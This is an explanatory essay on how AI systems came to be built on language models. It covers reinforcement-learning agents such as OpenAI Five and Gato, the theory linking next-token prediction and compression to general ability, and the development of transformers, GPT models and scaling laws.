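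OpenAI also put an enormous amount of computing power into a single video game, Dota 2. Two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes, each seeing only part of the map. In a game of that length, OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions for each of its characters. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it over ten months, mostly against its latest version and sometimes against older ones. Training took about 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day. According to Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, this gave OpenAI Five about 40,000 years of experience.

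In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public, or 99 percent excluding the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. However, the games allowed only 17 of Dota 2's 117 characters and banned some items. Hand-written code also handled some of OpenAI Five's decisions, such as the order in which to buy items, and the system received game data directly instead of having to read the screen.

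The project also shows how hard it can be to reuse experience even within one game. Dota 2 and the training software kept changing, so Berner and colleagues developed methods, which they called surgery, for carrying the network over to each new version without losing skill, and used them more than twenty times. They then trained a new network from scratch on the final version, using about a fifth as much computing power, and it beat the original in over 98 percent of games. The new network benefited from what the researchers had learned along the way, but the old one had levelled off at a lower standard despite training for much longer.

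Akkaya and colleagues tried to transfer a skill from simulation to the physical world. They trained a neural network to control a five-fingered robot hand holding a Rubik's cube, using only simulated practice, equivalent to roughly 13,000 years. Existing software worked out which faces to turn, so the network only had to learn how to turn them without dropping the cube. Because no simulation reproduces friction or the hand's movements exactly, the researchers varied such properties at random and automatically widened the variation as the network improved.

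More varied training helped on a simpler task, turning a block to a given orientation. A network trained with a fixed amount of variation, chosen by hand, averaged 2.7 successes in a row on the real robot. The best network trained with automatically widening variation averaged 32, although it also trained for longer. An older network had averaged 18.8 on an earlier version of the robot, but it averaged only 4.0 on the same task after OpenAI changed the equipment.

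DeepMind made training much more varied with XLand, software that generates three-dimensional worlds and games with different goals. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes how each generation of agents learned partly from the best agent of the previous one. Of the games kept out of training, the final agents played many competently and failed completely at only a small percentage, which were also impossible for people.

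DeepMind's Adaptive Agent could also learn from experience within a new task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that it worked out unfamiliar 3D problems as quickly as people do, by trying things and remembering what happened. It did this without changing its parameters, which is a form of in-context learning. The researchers attribute this result to a large and varied set of tasks, a network with a large memory, and a curriculum that favoured tasks at the limit of the agent's ability. An agent can therefore develop in-context learning through simulated practice, without reading any text. But the new problems came from the same kind of simulated world as the old ones, so solving them was not evidence that the agent could learn an unrelated task such as bookkeeping.

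### One network for 604 tasks

Unlike AlphaZero, DeepMind's Gato used one network for very different tasks. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) converted text, images, button presses and robot joint movements into sequences of tokens, then trained a network like a language model's to predict the text and the actions. With the same 1.2 billion parameters, the network could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm.

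Gato learned to act by copying examples, which for simulated tasks came mainly from specialist agents that had already learned each task by reinforcement learning. On more than 450 of 604 tasks, it got over half of the specialist's score, counting random play as zero. It reached at least the average human score in 23 Atari games, whereas a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44. Because Gato's capacity was limited, training on so many kinds of task seems to have weakened its play. Reed and colleagues had kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time, and they found that larger versions did better. The Atari network beat the average human only in games where the specialist agents it copied had done so.

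The evidence that Gato's training transferred to new tasks was mixed. Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of training, then gave a smaller version of Gato a limited number of examples of each. Earlier training on all the other data helped most on two of them, balancing a pole and assembling an object with a simulated robot arm. In a task about collecting apples in a 3D world, earlier training on similar worlds was enough for a nearly perfect score. In the Atari game Boxing, a network with no earlier training did best, possibly because the game looked so different from the rest of the data.

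Gato's best result came from the real robot arm. Gato had already been trained to stack red blocks on blue ones, and after 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded at the new task 60 percent of the time. A network trained only on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato's earlier training therefore helped it learn new tasks, most clearly those similar to the tasks it had been trained on.

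### Would richer environments have been enough?

These learning systems needed either a simulator in which they could fail millions of times or a large set of examples. Someone also had to define success precisely enough for a computer to score it. The systems usually started with random parameters, so they had no knowledge from elsewhere. They could learn only what the environment or the examples contained, so a chess program couldn't learn from chess that people sometimes let their children win.

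One reply is that the environments were too poor, and that agents in richer ones would have become general. Natural selection suggests this is possible in principle, since it produced human intelligence by a kind of trial and error in a very rich environment. The robot hand and the XLand agents also support this on a smaller scale, because more varied training made them more adaptable.

Variety can make learning harder, though. *SEAgent* (2025) describes an agent that teaches itself to use computer software, starting from a model already trained on text and images. An agent trained on several programs at once did worse than agents that each specialised in one. But when the researchers trained the specialists first, taught a single model to imitate their successes and then let it practise on all the programs, it outperformed the specialists. This is more encouraging than Gato's results, but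 in both cases specialists had to master the tasks first, so it doesn't show how to learn tasks for which nobody can train a specialist. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still lists working across diverse environments and tasks as a central challenge.

The larger difficulty is building the environments. An agent that learned medicine or law only by practice would need patients who describe their symptoms and judges who respond to arguments. Simulating them convincingly would require much of the general intelligence that the simulation was supposed to produce. Practising on real people would avoid that problem, but it would be slow and often dangerous. Even 10,000 robots working day and night would need four years to collect as much experience as OpenAI Five had of one video game. Nobody had simulated hospitals and courtrooms on that scale, but people had already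 written a great deal about what happens in them.

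## Why would predicting text teach a machine general abilities?

During pretraining, a language model only has to estimate how likely each token is to come next in existing text. It never treats a patient or argues a case, and nobody explains to it what the words mean. The argument that it can still acquire general abilities without such practice depends on how training scores its predictions and on what the text records.

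### Log loss and perplexity

Suppose a text continues with three tokens, and just before each one the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The penalty for each token, its log loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. With logarithms to base 2, the three tokens cost 1, 2 and 3 bits. That makes 6 bits in total, or 2 bits per token. For a text of n tokens, the average is

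$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to token x<sub>i</sub> after seeing the tokens before it. Researchers often report 2 to the power of L instead, which they call perplexity. In the example it is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens.

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one in a thousand, its loss on that token is about 10 bits. Average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If "tea" follows a phrase 70 percent of the time and "coffee" 30 percent, a model that gives them exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.88 bits. One that gives "tea" 90 percent and "coffee" 10 percent averages 1.10 bits, although both models rank "tea" first.

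Every token in the training text provides this kind of feedback, and nobody has to write a reward function or label the data, because the text contains the correct answer.

### Prediction and compression

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon used a guessing game to measure how much information a letter of English carries. A subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and Shannon gave the correct letter after each wrong guess. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the subject guessed 89 correctly, or 69 percent. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

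Shannon then wrote the passage out again with a dash for every correct guess, keeping only the letters that the subject had got wrong. He pointed out that this reduced text still contained all the information in the original. An identical twin who always made the same guesses as the subject could recover the original, because a dash would confirm the twin's guess and a letter would correct it. The better the twins were at guessing, the fewer letters the reduced text would need. No two people are alike enough for this, but a computer program can make exactly the same predictions each time it runs.

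If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits of information. Knowing how common each one is reduces this to 4.03 bits, and knowing which pairs are common reduces it to 3.32. Shannon estimated that with up to 100 letters of context, it falls to about one bit. A subject who could see the previous 100 letters guessed the next one correctly on the first try 80 times out of 100. Letter-pair frequencies can't explain that score, because the subject was also using vocabulary, grammar and the sense of the passage.

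The order of someone's guesses doesn't show how confident they were, so Shannon's method gives only an upper and a lower limit. *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (Cover and King, 1978) had people bet instead. Players divided their money among the 27 symbols and got back 27 times their bet on the right one. A player who always put half on the right symbol would multiply the money by 13.5 each time. Cover and King's formula converts that growth into 1 bit per symbol, which is the log loss for a probability of 1/2. The bets serve as probabilities, and the player with the lowest log loss makes the most money.

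*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how arithmetic coding uses such probabilities to make files smaller. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first token a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice for the token that actually came, divides that slice among the possible second tokens, and repeats this for each token in the text. In the three-token example, it keeps half of the interval, then a quarter of that half, then an eighth of what remains. The final slice is 1/64 wide, and since there are 64 six-digit binary numbers, about six digits are enough to identify it. The example's total log loss was also 6 bits. Rounding adds a bit or two for the whole text, however long it is. To decompress the file, a second copy of the model makes the same predictions, and each token is recovered by checking which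 slice the number falls in. Training a model to minimise log loss is therefore the same as training it to compress its data as much as possible.

Delétang and colleagues used this to test whether a model trained on text could find patterns in other kinds of data. They took Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on websites, books and code. They gave it small grey patches of photographs and short pieces of recorded speech, each 2,048 bytes long. According to their results table, it compressed the images to 48.0 percent of their original size and the speech to 21.0 percent. (Their abstract gives 43.4 and 16.4 percent.) PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the images to 58.5 percent, and FLAC, designed for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3 percent.

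This method is impractical for storing photographs, because the decompressing computer also needs the model, which takes up 140 gigabytes, and the test files were only one gigabyte each. The result is more interesting as evidence about learning. Chinchilla had almost certainly never trained on raw images or sound, so it had to pick up their regularities, such as the tendency of neighbouring points to be about equally bright, from the 2,048 bytes in its context. This ability is called in-context learning. Much smaller networks that Delétang and colleagues trained only on Wikipedia couldn't do it. One of them compressed Wikipedia text to 17 percent of its original size but made the images more than twice as large.

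Chinchilla had become a good general pattern finder, at least over short stretches of data, but the test doesn't show that it could tell what was in the photographs. When the researchers gave it the left half of each row of an image and had it continue, the result was less noisy than an ordinary compression program's, but still incoherent. Knowledge of subjects such as cats or contracts has to come from the text itself.

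### What a predictor has to know

A language model might be trained on a large file of multiplication problems, one of which reads "4,817 × 2,936 = 14,142,712". If the model can't multiply, its prediction loss may be as high as 3.3 bits for each digit of the answer, or about 27 bits in all. Learning to multiply would reduce that loss to almost nothing. The model could instead memorise the answers, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and a general procedure takes up far less room than a table of that size.

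The same reasoning applies to other kinds of text. Minutes of meetings record plans, court judgments record arguments, and newspapers report events. The next words in a judgment depend partly on the law and the facts of the case, so a model that can apply the law to the facts should predict them better than one that has only learned legal phrases. To predict all these kinds of text very well, a model would have to represent much of what produced them.

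Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made this argument to NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a conversation transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He called text "a projection of the world" and said that a network that compresses it well learns something about the people and situations behind it. His example was the last page of a detective novel, where the detective has gathered everyone together and is about to say the criminal's name. A reader who has followed the clues has a much better chance of predicting the next word than one who has only noticed how detectives talk.

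The argument is strongest as an explanation of how pretraining can avoid narrowness. AlphaZero's training rewarded only winning a board game. In pretraining, any knowledge that makes some text easier to predict can lower the loss, whether it concerns chemistry, jealousy or the rules of cricket, so nobody has to decide in advance which abilities the model will need. Because the model uses the same parameters for all of this text, what it learns from one subject can help with another.

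It is much weaker as a prediction of what a real model will learn. If there are eight equally likely suspects, solving the crime reduces the total loss by 3 bits. Over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is 0.00003 bits per token, and the model could probably reduce its loss far more by getting better at punctuation. Average loss can therefore be quite low before a model can follow a plot. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* mentions a statistical language model from 1996 that needed only 1.22 bits per character, which isn't far from Shannon's estimate for people. The two figures come from different texts, so the comparison is rough, but nobody would have expected that model to work out who the murderer was. If reasoning affects only a small part of the loss, a model may learn it late in training.

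A model could also guess the culprit without following any clues, by learning that crime writers like to choose someone the reader doesn't suspect. Sometimes the writer withholds the decisive fact, and then even a perfect predictor would have to divide its probability among several suspects. An OpenAI speaker explained in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023) that a model can't see the future but can narrow down the possibilities.

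The detective story shows what an ideal predictor would do if the clues were sufficient. Sutskever goes further and holds that real models come closer to this ideal as their predictions improve. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with Patel, he also disputed that predicting tokens must limit a model to human level. Whether he is right about real models depends on what they learn in training, which researchers can investigate by examining the network's internals.

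### A neuron for mood and a board for Othello

Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found an early example in 2017. They trained a network, older in design than today's language models, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training data had no labels showing whether a review was favourable, yet one unit, or artificial neuron, came to track how positive the review was. Using only that unit's value, the researchers correctly sorted about 92 percent of film reviews into positive and negative.

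Tracking the mood of a review makes sense as a way to reduce log loss, because someone who has just complained about a broken zip is more likely to write "disappointed" than "delighted". Sutskever told Huang that the result strongly influenced OpenAI's thinking before its first GPT model. At the time, he said, the hard part was realising that predicting the next token was worth doing. However, mood affects nearly every sentence in a review, so the training signal was strong. The result doesn't show that a network will also learn things that matter only once in a whole book.

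Othello allows a stricter test, because researchers know exactly what a predictor should keep track of. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "D3, C5". The training data included neither the board nor the rules. Working out which discs had turned over could help the model predict legal moves.

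The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the numbers inside Othello-GPT. The probe could reconstruct most of the board. But a probe can pick up information that a model contains and never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal numbers to represent a disc of a different colour. Othello-GPT then predicted moves that suited the altered board. It was using something like a board to choose its moves, which is good evidence that prediction can lead a network to represent the situation the symbols describe.

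The representation is less complete than this suggests. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello would also rely on the board when learning something new. They gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained each network further on 100 labelled examples, and checked its answers on other games. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board have the same label, so a network that relies on the board should give them the same answer. It should also distinguish between different boards.

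A transformer (the type of network used in today's language models) trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike, while one that had never seen the game scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. Four other types of network improved on the first measure after training on Othello but got worse on the second. Yet all the trained networks predicted the game well, with about 90 percent of their first choices being legal moves.

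Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason when they trained a network to output the whole board. It often got some squares wrong while still getting the set of legal moves exactly right. Two different boards can allow the same moves, so confusing them doesn't increase the network's loss on the next token. The researchers connect this with a 2024 study by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb. In the multiplication example above, a model can get the last digit of a product from the last digits of the two numbers, and roughly guess the first digit from their size. Each trick lowers the loss a little, but together they may fall well short of knowing how to multiply.

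### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment borrows from the history of astronomy. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling objects and tides:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The force F depends on the masses of the two bodies, m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub>, and on the distance r between them. G is a constant. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

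Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position in solar systems it hadn't seen. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. If it had already been using something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but its force predictions for our own solar system were poor.

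To find out what rule the network was following, the researchers had a program search for the formula that best matched the network's predictions of force. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which doesn't include distance. The same program found the correct law from the predictions of a simpler learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was possible.

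An orbit doesn't reveal everything that determines the force. A light planet's path is the same whatever its own mass, so no predictor could infer that mass from the path. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known values of the force from each test orbit in the additional training. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and the network still produced a nonsensical law.

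*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring points were no more alike than those for points at opposite ends of the solar system. The network had to learn from examples which points were close together, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues examined how the trained network represented the tokens, a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. A network that can't measure distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

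They trained new transformers on ordinary numerical coordinates, adding random noise so that the networks learned to cope with their own small errors. When a network was given 100 earlier positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit from the network almost perfectly and the force less well, so it had learned to describe the orbit as Kepler did. When it was given only two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly and the dimensions of the ellipse less well.

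A little mechanics explains why. If the positions are a short time Δt apart, the next one is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{next}} \approx 2\,\mathbf{r}_{\text{now}} - \mathbf{r}_{\text{before}} + \mathbf{a}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term adds the effect of its acceleration, a, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse, so the network has to work out the acceleration. In Liu and colleagues' data the central star always had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position, which made it easier to work out.

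This reply defends the transformer better than it defends the argument from prediction. The researchers got the network to learn a Newtonian model by restricting its input, which they could do because they already knew the answer. With a longer record, the network fitted ellipses instead, and its predictions were more accurate. Knowing about forces doesn't improve predictions when the data contain only orbits. Liu and colleagues suspect that it would help in situations unlike any in the training data, where a curve that fitted the past may no longer apply.

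A language model's training data are far more varied. They include descriptions of tides, falling apples and rocket launches, as well as physics textbooks, so one law of gravity could improve predictions in many places. It seems reasonable to expect this variety to favour general rules, but the orbit experiments can't confirm that, because each network was trained on only one kind of data. They do show that excellent predictions on familiar material are poor evidence that a model has found the underlying rule.

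### Can form alone give meaning?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a more basic objection in 2020. They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and what a speaker wants to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A model trained only on text is given only the form. They conclude that it can't learn meaning, however much text it is trained on.

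"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates its argument with an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, and a highly intelligent octopus taps it. After listening for a long time, the octopus can predict the replies well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of them. Small talk goes smoothly, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't work out what would help, and the deception fails.

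One reply is that the octopus had too little to read. The two islanders may never have mentioned bears, but a language model has read millions of descriptions of animals, tools and emergencies, many written for readers who had never seen them. Current models can give usable answers to questions like the islander's. That counts against the practical half of the argument, the claim that a system without access to the world would visibly fail as soon as someone needed real help.

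Text also preserves more of the world's structure than the objection might suggest. Liu and colleagues cite work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that a map of the world emerges from the numbers inside a language model. Nobody showed the model a map, but travel reports, addresses and news stories contain enough clues about which places are near each other. Bender and Koller could answer that a map is still only a pattern of relations, and that nothing in it connects the point labelled "Lyon" to the actual city. Whether understanding requires such a connection is a philosophical question that better predictions won't settle. But the pattern is often what matters for abilities. A model that has the distances right can plan a journey whether or not it understands the word "Lyon".

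The objection also applies less directly to current models, since developers now train them on images and sound too. But this doesn't prove that text alone would have been enough. A text predictor can learn little about things people rarely write down, such as how hard to grip an egg.

### Universal prediction

Genewein and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think that prediction could lead a long way. They begin with an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s, which combines the predictions of every possible computer program. Delétang and colleagues write the probability it gives to a sequence x as

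$$S(x) = \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, q(x)$$

Here q is a program that makes predictions, q(x) is the probability it gives to the sequence, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. As in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, each extra bit halves a program's weight. Every term in the sum is positive, so S(x) is at least as large as any single term. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 S(x) \le -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q)$$

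The left side is the ideal predictor's total log loss, which can never exceed the total loss of any program q by more than q's length in bits. Suppose the best program for predicting human writing is a megabyte long, or about 8 million bits. The ideal predictor isn't given that program in advance, but over a trillion tokens its average loss would be at most 0.000008 bits per token higher than the program's. More generally, if a short enough program can predict something, the ideal predictor will soon predict it almost as well.

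Like Legg and Hutter's score, S(x) cannot be computed exactly, but a neural network can learn to imitate the same kind of reasoning on a smaller scale. Suppose researchers train a network to predict many sequences of coin tosses, each from a coin with a different bias, with every bias equally likely. After seven heads in ten tosses, the prediction with the lowest expected log loss is a two-thirds chance of heads, so training pushes the network towards that answer. Once it has learned this, the network can estimate a new coin's bias from a few tosses without any change to its parameters. If the sequences came from a wide range of computer programs instead of coins, the same training would push the network towards Solomonoff's predictor.

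Internet text also comes from a huge variety of processes, such as arguments, calculations, games and conversations. Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining on such varied text can be seen as a limited approximation of universal prediction, and that the approximation improves with scale. On this view, we should expect in-context learning, because the model has to work out from the beginning of each document what kind of process is producing it.

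A predictor doesn't choose what to do, however. It might correctly predict that a chess player will resign after a certain move, but finding a better move still requires comparing the alternatives. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, adds planning to Solomonoff's predictor. It predicts what might follow from each action and chooses the one with the highest expected reward. MuZero did something similar for single games by searching through its learned model's predictions. The corresponding approach for language models is to pretrain a very broad predictor, then add search and planning, which use extra computation when the model runs. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far today's agent software does this, and whether reinforcement learning teaches models to plan internally.

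They also concede that the whole case is "neither complete nor conclusive". It assumes that the network can represent a good enough predictor and that training can find it, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee either. A few lines of code can generate all of Vafa and colleagues' orbits, and the ideal predictor would quickly give most of its weight to short programs like that. But the transformer, after training on 20 billion tokens of orbits, still behaved as if each sample of solar systems had its own law of gravity.

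AIXI has problems even as an ideal. Doing best on average over all computable worlds may not make an agent useful in this one. AIXI's optimality also ignores how much computation is needed, and known brute-force methods for approximating it need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and reliable planning, and that these weaknesses could turn out to be basic faults in the approach.

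They claim only that theory gives no clear reason why pretraining followed by further training must stop short of superintelligence. Theory also gives no estimate of how much text and computing power a useful approximation would need. Laboratories could find that out only by training larger models and measuring how far the loss fell.

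## Why did AI laboratories choose language models?

OpenAI moved to language models gradually between 2018 and 2020, as a small project kept improving whenever researchers enlarged it. In 2018, the company trained GPT-1, its first GPT language model, with about one petaflop/s-day of computation, compared with about 770 for its Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five. GPT-3 used about 3,640 in 2020.

OpenAI's robotics work was harder to build on. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the company spent years teaching a robot to solve one specific problem. OpenAI later closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, said in 2021 that a shortage of data had held the team back, while other fields had plenty.

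### The transformer

The network that learned to track the mood of Amazon reviews in 2017 was recurrent. A recurrent network reads one token or character at a time and updates a running summary of what it has read. It can't process the 500th token until it has finished the 499th, so much of a large computer sits idle. Information from early in the text also has to survive hundreds of updates.

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the transformer, which lets each token draw directly on other tokens. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values:

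$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of each query, and softmax produces the weights. Information from a name can reach a pronoun 300 tokens later in a single step.

During training the whole text already exists, so a transformer can predict every token in a passage at once, as long as the software hides the later tokens from each prediction. Almost all the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics chips do very fast. The number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length, and a finished model still has to write one token at a time. But the design let laboratories train one language model on thousands of chips. Sutskever told Huang in their 2023 conversation that OpenAI's researchers recognized the transformer's advantages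 the day after the paper came out and switched to it.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

Alec Radford and colleagues trained GPT-1, a transformer with 117 million parameters, to predict the text of about 7,000 unpublished books. They then trained it a little further on labelled examples, separately for each task. They rewrote each task as a string of tokens so that one model could fit many tasks. For a question with four possible answers, the model processed the passage and question four times, each time with a different answer attached, and a small added layer scored the four versions. GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 data sets. Its average score fell by nearly 15 percent without pretraining, and by 5.6 points when a recurrent network replaced the transformer.

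A few months later, Google's BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, compared with GPT-1's 72.8. BERT learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The scores favored BERT's design, but it was less suited to writing, where only the preceding text is available.

OpenAI continued with next-token prediction and, in 2019, dropped the adaptation step. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* argued that the web contains demonstrations of many tasks, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. A model has to do the task to predict such pages well, so a user can request the task by writing the beginning of a suitable page. To get a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") after an article and let the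 model continue.

GPT-2's summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. In translating French into English, it scored about a third as high as the best systems that learned without paired translations. Even that was surprising, because the researchers had tried to remove pages in other languages from the training data, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

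GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many, and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its in-context learning was good enough to pick up a task from a prompt such as this one:

```
Write the opposite of each word.
hot: cold
early: late
generous:
```

The most likely continuation is a word such as "mean". In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues compared prompts with no examples, one example and several examples.

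| Test (percent correct) | No examples | One | Several |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Adding five-digit numbers | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |

On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A version of BERT trained on each task scored 69.0, and the best specially trained system scored 89.0. On one of the component tests, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues left open how much GPT-3 was learning from the examples and how much it was recognising tasks it had met in training. This mattered less to OpenAI's plans than the finding that larger models benefited more from examples.

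### The bet on computing power

Some people at OpenAI had expected this. Dario Amodei, who led research there before co-founding Anthropic, had worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, where the networks improved each time he gave them more data and made them larger. In 2017 he wrote an internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the memo played down clever techniques and listed a few things that mattered, including computing power, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement. The memo was not specifically about language, and winning at Dota 2 could also have served as such an objective.

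Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a similar argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He found that, over seventy years of AI, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helped at first and pleased the researchers, but search and learning, general methods that could use more computing power, later overtook those programs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson fits AlphaZero at least as well as it fits GPT-3, so it is an argument for scalable methods in general. Sutton himself doubts that language models are the right method.

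Neither Amodei's memo nor Sutton's essay said how much improvement a given amount of money would buy. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many transformers of different sizes and found that, with enough data, the loss L followed a simple curve:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

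N is the number of parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary. Doubling N reduces the loss by about 5 percent, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. The loss followed similar curves for data and computing power, in the latter case over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the number of layers made little difference. A laboratory could now train small models, fit a line to their losses and estimate the loss of a larger model before paying to train it.

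Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra computing power to make models larger. They recommended that a laboratory with ten times as much computing power make its model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 and Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, followed this pattern. Both trained on 300 billion tokens.

Two years later DeepMind found that this advice was wrong. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models and fitted a formula that includes size and data together:

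$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

D is the number of training tokens. The loss is measured in natural-logarithm units, each worth about 1.44 bits. The constant 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people could have continued the text in more than one way. The other two terms are the loss added by too small a model and too little data.

For Gopher, the size penalty is 0.05 and the data penalty is 0.25, which gives a loss of about 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss therefore came from a shortage of text. By this formula, even an infinitely large model trained on the same 300 billion tokens would only have lowered the loss to about 1.94. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so a model a quarter of the size can be trained on four times as much text with the same amount of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues did this with Chinchilla,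 training its 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.08 and its data penalty is 0.16, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Chinchilla used similar computing power to Gopher and scored 67.5 percent on a broad examination of academic and professional subjects, compared with Gopher's 60 percent. The new rule was to increase size and data in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two.

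The formula also contained an error. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), reconstructed the data from a published chart and noticed that the fitted curve missed them. Taken literally, it recommended several times more than 20 tokens per parameter, in conflict with the paper's own other estimates. A member of the original team confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected version is

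$$L = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

The refitted scaling law predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. It still supports training on about 20 tokens per parameter, but it halves Chinchilla's predicted advantage and raises the floor, the lowest loss the law allows, from 1.69 to 1.82. Scaling laws are good at predicting the loss of the next larger model but less reliable at predicting where improvement ends, since no experiment comes near the floor.

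### Sudden abilities

A laboratory can't infer from a predicted loss what a model will be able to do. The second-largest version of GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters, added two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, whereas the full model was nearly always right. Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such jumps in 2022. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

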